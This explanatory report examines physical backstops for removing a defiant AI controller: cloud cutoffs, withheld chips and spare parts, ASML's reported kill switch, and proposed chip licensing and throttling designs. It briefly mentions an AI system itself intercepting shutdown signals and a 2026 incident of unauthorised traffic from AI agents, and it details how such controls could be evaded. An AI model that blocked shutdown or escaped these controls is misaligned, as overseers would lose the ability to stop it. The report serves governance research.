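# Physical leverage over data centres and chips as a backstop for removing AI controllers

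## Why would removing an AI controller need a physical backstop?

An AI controller is the person, board, company or state body that decides how to train, run and use an advanced AI system. Shareholders can vote out a board, a board can dismiss a chief executive, a court can order a company to stop, and some future international body might do the same on behalf of everyone. All of these measures rely on the controller complying. Physical leverage is the proposed response to a defiant controller, meaning one who refuses to comply with a valid removal or an order to stop.

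AI runs on specialised chips in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity, and someone other than the controller usually has power over some of those things. That party may be a host state (the state where a data centre stands, or whose law governs the data centre's owner), a cloud provider (a company that owns data centres and rents out their computing power) or a chip supplier (a company that designs, makes or services AI chips, or makes the machines that produce them). Here, a lever is any means of forcing a controller to yield by acting on the physical things it depends on.

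### Winning the vote and losing the building

A dispute in the chip industry shows that a decision to remove someone can be made without being carried out. Arm, a British chip designer, sold the majority of its Chinese business in 2018 and kept a minority stake in the resulting joint venture, Arm China. On 4 June 2020, after an internal investigation, the venture's board dismissed its chief executive, Allen Wu, by a vote that the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported as seven to one. Wu stayed in place, and Arm complained in a statement, reported by Che Pan in the *South China Morning Post*, that he refused to step down or hand over the company chop, its official seal.

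The chop is a seal, and in China whoever holds it can bind the company. Wu had it, so he could keep signing for Arm China. SemiAnalysis reported that he dismissed executives loyal to Arm and hired guards, paid by Arm China, who kept Arm out of the offices. The board had named two interim chiefs to replace him, but Wu rallied the staff to his side, according to TechRadar's *Arm sacks China boss over secret Cayman Islands activity*. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* describes how, nearly two years later, Arm went to court for new registration papers and a new seal, and two new co-chief executives took over. Wu again refused to leave, according to ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*, though by then it was Arm China itself that announced his refusal.

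The board had the votes from the start, but it did not control the seal, the staff or the premises, and it regained them only when the Chinese legal system produced a replacement seal. That remedy would work poorly for AI. A seal has force only while banks, registries and courts honour it, so a state can make one worthless by recognising another. An AI system will keep working for anyone who has the passwords, a copy of the model and enough powered machines, whatever a court has ruled about that person's right to it.

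*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes institutional control from technical control. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a system should stop. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop it. The paper deals with institutional control and openly assumes technical control. That assumption fails with a defiant controller, which still controls the machines even though the body that decided to stop it has full authority.

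### Four results that "removal" can mean

"Removing a controller" can mean any of four results, and a lever that produces one can be useless for another.

- The controller is *deterred*: it backs down because it expects someone to use the lever.
- The system *stops*: the machines no longer run it, whoever is nominally in charge.
- Control *passes*: somebody else now decides what the system does.
- The person *leaves office*: the title, the salary and the legal authority end.

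The Arm China case shows that losing office, losing control and ceasing to operate are separate events. The board considered Wu removed in June 2020, but control did not pass until 2022, and the business kept running throughout. The opposite could also happen, with a data centre shut down while its controller keeps the title and waits for it to restart. A controller might also resign without resistance but keep a copy of the model, in which case the removal would be legally complete but ineffective in practice.

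Deterrence takes the fewest resources of the four, since a threat that works needs almost none, but it works only if the target believes the threat. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a regulator's warning has little force when its recipient knows no order will follow, and they cite Credit Suisse as a cautionary case. The Swiss financial regulator used many of its broad powers over the bank through the years but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

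Cutting the electricity to a data centre is like the veto of the Roman tribunes, who could halt the business of the state but could not run it. The tribunes' veto is one of the fifty historical mechanisms that Rosenbacke and colleagues collect. A single party with access to a switch can cut the electricity, without any skill in AI or a plan for what happens afterwards.

Putting a new controller in charge takes much more than stopping the old one. The successor needs the administrative passwords, a usable copy of the model, engineers willing to work, and suppliers who will keep delivering. Stopping the system can make this harder if the shutdown damages equipment or gives the old controller a reason to erase the model first. A compute cutoff (ending a controller's access to chips, cloud services, electricity or networks) therefore achieves at best part of a replacement. Seizure, which means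 taking possession of the site, its equipment or the company that runs it, comes closer but is much harder to carry out.

### What there is to cut off

These chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them for computer graphics, but they also suit AI because they carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Google makes its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit, or TPU. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Since some chips are more powerful than others, analysts convert them to a common unit. The research group Epoch AI uses "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

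Data centres house the chips and the cooling, networking and power equipment they need. As of November 2026, the largest AI site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, while the city of San Diego averages about 800. Data centres this large are hard to hide, though Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some might be underground or inside other industrial plants.

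A controller need not own any of this. Cloud providers rent out compute, and the tenant sends instructions to the machines over a network. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, predominantly use capacity that belongs to firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as excludable, meaning that whoever physically has a chip can generally keep everyone else from using it. A cloud provider can therefore generally cut off its own tenant, in the crudest case by unplugging the network cable or the power.

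Training an AI model means showing it vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the strength of the connections inside it. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and the finished weights, which are stored as a file, are in effect the model. Kimi K3, a leading model whose Chinese maker, Moonshot AI, has published its weights for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion of them. At roughly four bits each, they take up about one and a half terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a second copy exists somewhere else, taking away the original achieves little. This is the main reason for aiming a backstop at hardware, since two people can't both have the same chip.

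Building a model and using it make very different demands on that hardware. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developing a model takes even more compute than that, because the final training run follows a long stretch of experiments, synthetic data generation and work on models that are never released (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI).

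Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, can take very few chips. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues guessed that a single copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of software for running models, lists one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or eight of AMD's MI355X, as enough for K3. The model only just fits, and Nvidia's slightly older B200 needs at least sixteen. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had an arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 Nvidia chips of an earlier generation, which is 2,500 times the eight needed to run K3. The ratio is only indicative, since the older chips are weaker and Moonshot may not have used all of them to train K3, and the strongest unpublished models may well need more than eight chips per copy. But the gap is so wide that corrections of this size hardly matter.

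Running AI still takes a lot of compute overall. A company that serves millions of people runs many copies at once, and Sastry and colleagues thought that most AI compute already went on running models rather than training them. But the minimum number of chips needed to run a model is shrinking. As a controller loses chips, it loses the ability to train a stronger model and to serve a mass public long before it loses the ability to run the model it already has. A few surviving copies would be of little use to a chatbot business. But if they could find security flaws in other people's networks, or help rebuild what the controller had lost, they might be enough to let it keep resisting removal.

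### Five tests and an invented case

Levers over compute differ so much that "could someone pull the plug?" is too vague to answer. Five tests make it more tractable.

*Reach* is the share of the controller's compute that the lever affects. Training an AI system takes far more compute than running it, so a lever that reaches 95 per cent of the compute may be enough to stop further training but not enough to stop the controller from running.

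*Speed* is the time between the decision and the moment the machines stop. Copying a file takes hours at most, so a slow lever gives the controller time to move the weights. The decision may also come late. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

*Precision* is about limiting harm to others. A cloud data centre that runs the controller may also serve hospitals and banks, and an electricity line may also supply a town.

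*Staying power* is how long whoever uses the lever can keep using it. A cloud provider that shuts out a large customer loses that customer's rent every month. A state that does so may lose tax revenue, jobs or an AI service its own ministries use. A controller with savings could wait until the provider or state gives in.

*Trigger* means who decides, and unlike the rest, it can't be improved by engineering. Even a switch that stopped everything at once and harmed no bystanders would be alarming if one official could press it on a whim. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, warns that centralising control over compute invites abuse by regulators, governments and companies. Still, a survey of policy options can leave the decider fairly open. Sastry and colleagues use "policymakers" for authorities in general, ideally legitimate ones, including lawmakers,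 coalitions of governments and decision-makers at AI companies, and specify which are most relevant as they go. But in a fight over who controls an AI system, people would mostly be fighting about who gets to decide.

To illustrate the tests, suppose a controller has 100 units of compute spread over four places, where a unit is a fixed number of H100-equivalents.

| Where the compute is | Units | Who has the machines | Host state |
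|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud X | 40 | Cloud X | A |
| Cloud Y | 20 | Cloud Y | A |
| The controller's first site | 25 | The controller | A |
| The controller's second site | 15 | The controller | B |

The mix of rented and owned machines is realistic for a large developer, though slightly simplified. Now suppose a body with a mandate to act for all of humanity votes to remove this controller. The body follows its own rules, and nobody disputes the count. The controller refuses to leave, changes the passwords and keeps paying the staff.

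The body has no police force, territory or chips. It can only send its decision to the two cloud providers, the two governments and the companies that supply and service the hardware, and ask them to act on it. Any of them might decline. The case therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether these parties, alone or together, could physically stop the 100 units or transfer control of them to someone else before the controller found a way around this. The second is who holds that power. If the removal takes effect only when state A consents, then the body that voted has only made a request, and state A looks like the removal holder, the party that can in practice bring about or block a removal whatever the formal rules say.

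## What does a controller depend on, and how fast would losing it hurt?

The companies and governments that receive the voting body's request differ widely in how directly they can act on the machines. A cloud provider can shut down its own servers within minutes. A company that equips chip factories can't, because the chips in those servers have already left the factory. A refusal by the suppliers furthest from the machines would take the longest to affect a controller, even though those suppliers have the fewest rivals and so look like the strongest levers.

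### From the chip factory to the plug

A chip starts as a pattern of circuits printed on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. ASML sells them to chip factories, not to AI developers.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia, its rival AMD and Google's chip partner Broadcom all depend on TSMC. A company that lost access to TSMC's factories could not quickly replace that supply, because a new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

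Each AI chip also carries stacks of fast memory. The memory industry had more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s, and CNAS now counts three main ones: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Chip design is a little less concentrated. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. AMD and China's Huawei also sell AI chips.

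By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so they are subject to American law wherever they build.

The location of the chips is less certain. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects, puts 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, based on Epoch AI's June 2025 research on large GPU clusters. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, drawn from customs records and domestic production, puts 72 per cent of the computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference need not mean that chips have moved. The newer one is the better guide to which governments have chips in their territory, and it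 leaves about 18 per cent in other countries, more than in China.

Thousands of companies around the world supply electricity, but a large data centre typically relies on one grid connection, and its owner can't replace hundreds of megawatts at short notice. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). On-site generators are the main alternative to the grid.

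A controller depends on network connections both inside and outside the building. The cables and switches inside join thousands of chips into one machine. Without them, nobody can do a large training run, though each server can still run a finished model that fits on it. If the outside lines go down, a tenant loses control at once because it has no other way in, but a controller with its own staff in the building can carry on from a keyboard there.

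### What has changed since 2024

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Besides being *excludable*, it is *detectable*, because large sites are hard to hide, and *quantifiable*, because people can measure, report and verify computing power. Its supply is also *concentrated*, because a few companies dominate chip design, ultraviolet printing and fabrication. The industry has grown several times over since then.

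Big data centres have become easier to detect. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest one has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Chips outside them are harder to track. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute into China through 2025. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which suggests that a removed controller could plausibly hide a few hundred chips.

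Outsiders can also measure compute only roughly, even though it is called "quantifiable". OpenAI publishes its power capacity, but Epoch AI can only estimate that it had between about 1.25 and 2.2 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind, the range is 1.0 to 2.5 million. An inspector with access to the building would get a much more precise figure, but a defiant controller is unlikely to let one in.

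Concentration has held up best. Ownership has become more concentrated, and TSMC's position shows no sign of weakening. The exception is chip design, where large developers have learned to use chips from several designers at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. No single designer could therefore cut off all its chips.

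A backstop depends most on excludability, the ability of whoever has the chips to deny others access to them. A data centre's owner can cut off a controller that is only a tenant, but if the controller owns the data centre, it can shut everyone else out.

### Tenants, owners and states

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about 500,000 of them at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. Amazon could therefore have cut off about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute by closing that campus.

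Tenants have since spread their computing across more landlords. In 2026 Anthropic added CoreWeave and signed a deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX. The SpaceX deal covers all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, a larger one nearby. Epoch AI puts the price at up to 15 billion dollars a year. OpenAI has signed with Google and Amazon. As a tenant adds landlords, each one can cut off a smaller share of its computing, so more of them would have to act together to cut off most of it.

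A tenant also keeps its machines only while it can pay for them. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A removed controller who lost access to the company's bank accounts might soon lose the machines too. Two of the landlords, Google and SpaceX, build rival models, so they'd have a commercial reason to welcome an eviction order.

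Cloud providers also sell access to their tenants' models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on machines that OpenAI doesn't operate. Epoch AI guesses that counting those machines would raise OpenAI's compute by around a quarter. A dismissed controller wouldn't control them, so Microsoft's customers would still have access to the model during a dispute over who ran OpenAI.

Google is the clearest case of a company that owns its compute. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds around 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it on TPUs that Google designed. No landlord can cut off its access to those machines. But Google depends on TSMC to make new TPUs, and in 2026 it reportedly missed its production targets because it had not secured enough factory capacity, according to CNAS.

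Who can cut off a controller's computing also depends on who the controller is. Google owns the machines that Google DeepMind uses, so it can lock out DeepMind's heads as it can any other customer. But nobody inside the company has authority over Google's own board, so outsiders trying to remove the board have to start with the power supply, the law or the next chip delivery. Meta and SpaceX also own large computing fleets, though Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave as well.

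A state that controls an AI system is its own host state, so unlike a company, it faces no higher authority on its territory that can send in the police or cut off the power. But it can still depend on foreign suppliers. In China, the best-equipped state after the United States, smuggled chips make up about a third of all compute, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. China could run its existing chips for years without anyone's permission, but it would struggle to keep pace.

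Most other governments are much weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states". CNAS tracks 184 government-backed AI projects. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system operated by the American company Oracle. A government in that position can send police to the building, but it depends on a foreign company to run the system inside.

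Even the United States can't supply itself with chips. It has most of the existing chips and most of their owners, but TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, ASML is Dutch, and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean. If an American government refused to give up an AI system, these foreign companies and their governments would be the only outsiders with much physical leverage, and they could only restrict the supply of new chips.

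### Refusing to sell

If a supplier refuses to sell to the controller, new deliveries end, but the controller keeps the chips it already has. The refusal harms the controller because it falls behind as everyone else adds chips.

Suppose rivals double their computing capacity every *d* months while the controller's stays constant. After *t* months, the ratio of the controller's capacity to theirs is 2^(−*t*/*d*) times its starting value. If *d* is nine, the ratio halves in nine months and falls to a quarter in eighteen.

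Nine months is a good value for *d*, the time the total stock of computing power takes to double, though the figure people usually quote for it measures growth in sales. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. The stock grew faster than sales for a while, because a surge in 2023 had made each quarter's sales large compared with everything sold before. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put the stock's growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the stock's latest annual growth at 2.6-fold, so it now doubles in about 8.7 months.

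The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or doubled about every six months. A controller whose computing power was frozen would fall behind sooner if its rivals grew at that rate.

| Months after the refusal | Relative position if rivals grow 2.6 times a year | Relative position if rivals grow 4 times a year |
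|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 9 | 49% | 35% |
| 18 | 24% | 13% |
| 36 | 6% | 2% |

The decline can be even steeper for particular uses. Li also tracks the capacity to run AI agents, measured by memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculation. That capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. At that rate, a controller that could buy no new hardware would lose half its share in about five and a half months.

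In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the best estimate of all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

But the formula compares a controller's compute with its rivals', and a defiant controller may not need to keep up with them. In the invented example, the controller has 100 units of compute when the suppliers refuse and still has 100 eighteen months later, while a rival that started with the same amount has about 420. The controller will probably have lost customers and its place at the frontier, but it can still run every model it had before the refusal.

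A large developer cut off from new chips can also keep training models. CNAS's index includes a South Korean consortium that trained a model with 519 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights) in about 73 days. It used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s, which have about the same raw speed as H100s. OpenAI had over a thousand times as much compute at the end of 2025. The Korean model isn't among the world's strongest, but a large developer could train much stronger ones for years without new chips.

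The freeze would not begin immediately, because a controller with uninstalled chips would keep growing for a while after its supplier refused to sell it more. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months between a chip's sale and its operation. On that assumption, only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

Suppliers can keep using this lever for a long time, at least while chips are short, because they can drop a customer and lose little revenue. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. CNAS reports that in March 2026, when uncertainty over regulation stalled sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved its factory slots at TSMC to newer chips that American firms had already ordered. In a glut, refusing to supply a customer would cost the supplier significant revenue every quarter.

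Withholding new chips would work poorly against some targets, though. A tenant rents its chips from a cloud provider, so Nvidia could refuse to serve it only by rationing the provider, which has many other customers, or by getting the provider to promise that the new machines would go to someone else. An owner or a state can try to buy through intermediaries, as Chinese buyers have done. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, despite American export controls. That would be more than half of Anthropic's compute at the time. A single blacklisted company would find smuggling harder than a country does, but it would also need far fewer chips to stay in business.

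### Spare parts, software and the chipmaking machines

Suppliers also have leverage over the controller because its hardware breaks and needs replacing. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing chips at a rate of about 9 per cent a year.

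That rate is probably too high, since a restart or repair clears many faults, though old chips may fail more often than new ones. At that rate, a controller with no replacements would have about 91 per cent of its chips left after one year and three-quarters after three. The invented controller would then still have about 30 of the 40 units at its own sites. Its 60 rented units wouldn't be affected, because the cloud providers would keep getting parts. Refusing spares therefore adds little to refusing new chips. It lowers the table's eighteen-month figure from 24 per cent to about 21.

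Cooling pumps, power equipment and network switches also fail, and a single failure can idle many chips at once. Many of these parts come from ordinary industrial suppliers, and a controller with a large site can strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

Withdrawing software support also works slowly, because the programs that operate a chip keep working after the maker stops updating them. The controller loses security fixes, which matters if hostile governments are trying to break in, and newer AI software may gradually stop running on its machines. If chips needed renewed permission from their maker every few weeks, the maker could stop them within weeks by refusing it, but the chips in today's data centres generally don't need such permission.

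Chipmaking machines depend on their maker far more closely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. The machines also need regular servicing, and Bloomberg reported that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. Nobody has tested the switch in public. Even if it doesn't exist, ASML could achieve much of the same effect more slowly by withholding parts and engineers. Operators can extend that delay somewhat by postponing maintenance, as CNAS notes TSMC has lately done to get more chips from its busiest lines.

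According to the Bloomberg report, the Dutch company ASML could shut down the production of chips. This wouldn't switch off AI running on existing chips, because a finished chip doesn't depend on the machine that printed its circuits and would run just as well after a shutdown.

The shutdown would also harm everyone who needs advanced chips, including the makers of phones and computers. In 2021, shortages of chips priced at a few dollars each cost the car industry an estimated 210 billion dollars, even though the chip factories were still running. Misjudged orders had caused those shortages. If TSMC, the world's main source of advanced chips, stopped production, the defiant controller's rivals would stop growing too. The formula for refused deliveries works only because *d* is short. A TSMC shutdown would make *d* very long, so a controller that already had a large installed stock would keep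 its lead.

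## Can AI chips be switched off from a distance?

As of December 2026, no publicly known mechanism lets an outsider remotely switch off the AI chips in ordinary data centres. Engineers have published several designs, but these exist only on paper or in simulation. A switch inside the chips would be useful because cutting off the supply of new chips doesn't stop the ones a controller already has. It would matter most at sites the controller owns, where no landlord can shut them down.

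Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for any feature of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) that lets an outside party verify, limit or stop the chip's use.

### How an expiring licence works

An expiring licence is a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or slows. It relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked numbers called keys. Whoever has the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The manufacturer puts the public key permanently into the chip, and the key holder keeps the private one. From then on, the cycle goes like this:

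1. The chip generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the key holder with a request for a licence.
2. The key holder writes a licence containing that number, a budget of computation and an end date, and signs it.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. If both are right, it adds the budget to its allowance.
5. The chip deducts from the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out or the end date passes, the chip stops or slows to a crawl until the owner loads a new licence.

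The random number changes every time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The chip needs no live connection to the key holder, so people also call the scheme offline licensing. The owner could carry the licence in on a memory stick.

The budget also needs an end date. Suppose each chip gets enough budget for 30 days at full speed. Without an end date, a controller who expected trouble could run a tenth of its chips at a time and make the licences last 300 days. The end date prevents this only if the chip has its own clock that the owner can't set back.

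Sending the chips a "stop" command would be simpler than requiring signed renewals to keep them running, but the owner controls the building's network and can unplug the cable or filter out the message. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, accept that a hostile person, or the AI system itself, may try to intercept or block an outside signal. With renewals, the key holder stops the chips by sending nothing, so there is no signal to block. To keep the chips running, the owner would have to forge a signature or tamper with the hardware. Trains use the same principle in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

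How quickly the chips stop depends on how long their licences last. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips will stop within about 15 days of the key holder refusing to renew, and the rest by day 30. A controller who saw the vote coming could renew every licence the day before and keep the chips running for the full month, which is plenty of time to copy the weights elsewhere. One-day licences would stop the chips much sooner, but a two-day failure at the licensing service would then stop every licensed chip in the world, whoever owned it.

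In other ways, remote shutdown would work unusually well. A key holder could stop all 40 units at the invented controller's own two sites without police, a court order or access to either building. Because each licence covers one chip, the key holder could leave everyone else's chips running. It could also keep refusing licences for years at almost no cost.

### Four designs

James Petrie, a researcher on hardware security for AI, has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how each block would check licences independently and control a piece of essential circuitry. If the licensed allowance ran out, the block would halt that circuitry and the chip would start producing errors.

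Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, so about 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Disabling a few blocks would not keep the chip running, because the rest would still stop it. But no single shield protects all the blocks, and Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit once designers add defences against tampering. Space alone shouldn't be a problem, since blocks twice as big would still take up only 1 per cent of the chip, though Ansari notes that the defences also use power and take design effort.

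*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting the lock in one place. In its design, FlexHEG, the AI chip and its memory share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all traffic in both directions. Besides stopping the chip, this processor could, for instance, prove to a rival state that a training run stayed under an agreed limit without revealing anything else about the model.

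FlexHEG could also work as an expiring licence. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, for example every three months. Three months is a long time to wait for a defiant controller's chips to stop working. The interval would be adjustable, but a change would presumably arrive in an update, so the controller could refuse it and keep using the chips until the old interval ended.

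If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Ansari points out that a single processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

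The cheapest design uses counters that chips already have. An H100's counters record how many operations it performs and how much data it moves. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, the chip would compare such counts with a licensed maximum, and its performance would drop to 1 per cent when the licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the business model isn't new. Ansari rates this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters, which engineers built for debugging.

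Slowing chips to 1 per cent of their normal speed might also be too little. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would still be at least 12,500 H100-equivalents, about eight times what the South Korean consortium used to train its model. Splitting work among a million slowed chips would waste some of their capacity, but a controller could still get a lot done with them, so a backstop needs to stop the chips completely.

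Ma and Forzani, of Princeton, would rather slow chips by degrees than shut them off. They object that a full shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They worry mainly about an AI system misbehaving by itself, when operators may be too unsure of the threat to stop everything. Their method restricts the chip's access to its own fast memory. They identified four controls and tested them on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Cutting a single resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent, and performance settled at the new level within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

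The effect depends on what the model is doing. Shrinking the chip's main cache badly slowed prompt reading but had almost no effect on answer writing. Adding delay to the cache did the reverse. An operator would therefore need to use several controls together, and some combinations cut performance more than their separate effects would suggest. Even so, an 80 per cent cut would leave the invented controller's 40 units doing the work of eight. The design also doesn't specify who sends the signal to slow down. To work against a defiant owner, it would need a trigger such as an expiring licence.

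All four designs depend on the chip's designer wanting the lock to work. If Google's board were the defiant controller, it would have controlled both the lock and the key on Google's TPUs since the chips were being designed. The same would be true of a Chinese government using Huawei chips. Petrie and colleagues partly address this by calling for open designs and a supply chain that all parties can monitor, but both require the designer to cooperate years before any dispute.

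### How close are they to working?

Ansari reviewed the research on compute governance from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering work on hardware security, and grouped the proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari then rated each on a four-point scale:

- *currently deployable*: working versions exist;
- *near-term*: the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research;
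- *requires R&D*: it is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype;
- *speculative*: it is a concept with no clear route to a product.

| Enforcement mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers refusing access | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for equipment; near-term for full control of production |
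| Licences to train large models | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if the chip enforces them |
| Limits on linking chips together | Near-term if imposed on the data centre; speculative inside the chip |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling or slowing chips remotely | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

The mechanisms that work today all act through people and institutions, such as a cloud provider that closes an account or a customs officer who stops a shipment. Mechanisms that would act inside the chip all still need research. These ratings are one engineer's reading of public documents, and Ansari acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret. But where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating, and advocates of these mechanisms don't claim much more progress. In *Toward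 a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" for halting dangerous training runs. They concede that mechanisms that need new hardware may not be ready to deploy.

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features that a remote off switch would need. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip accepts only signed firmware when it starts up and can prove to an outsider what it is running. Nvidia added these features to protect customers who share cloud machines. They do not protect the chip against an owner with physical access. Nobody has yet manufactured either Petrie's blocks or a FlexHEG device and tested it against such an attack.

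Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, and that these would take about four more years to spread widely enough. If the firms began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari thinks governments can impose them only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, and that this dominance might end between 2032 and 2036.

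The chips already in use are a bigger problem. On this timetable, licensed chips could ship in mid-2028 at the earliest. If the world's stock keeps growing at its latest rate, it will by then reach roughly 220 million H100-equivalents, none of which would need permission to run.

Suppose every chip sold after that had a licence. Ignoring wear, the unlicensed chips would make up 38 per cent of the stock after one year, 15 per cent after two and about 2 per cent after four, which fits the estimate that licensing would take four years to spread. But those chips would still provide the same 220 million H100-equivalents of compute. A controller with a large share of them could lose every licence on its newer chips and still have more compute than any developer has today. For years, licensing would therefore limit a controller little more than refusing to sell it chips would.

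A firmware update could perhaps add a weak form of licensing to older chips, since the H100 already has counters and checks signatures. But the owner has to install the update, and a controller that has refused to leave won't do so. Chip suppliers could require the update earlier, while relations were still good, as a condition of sale or support.

### Who could break the lock?
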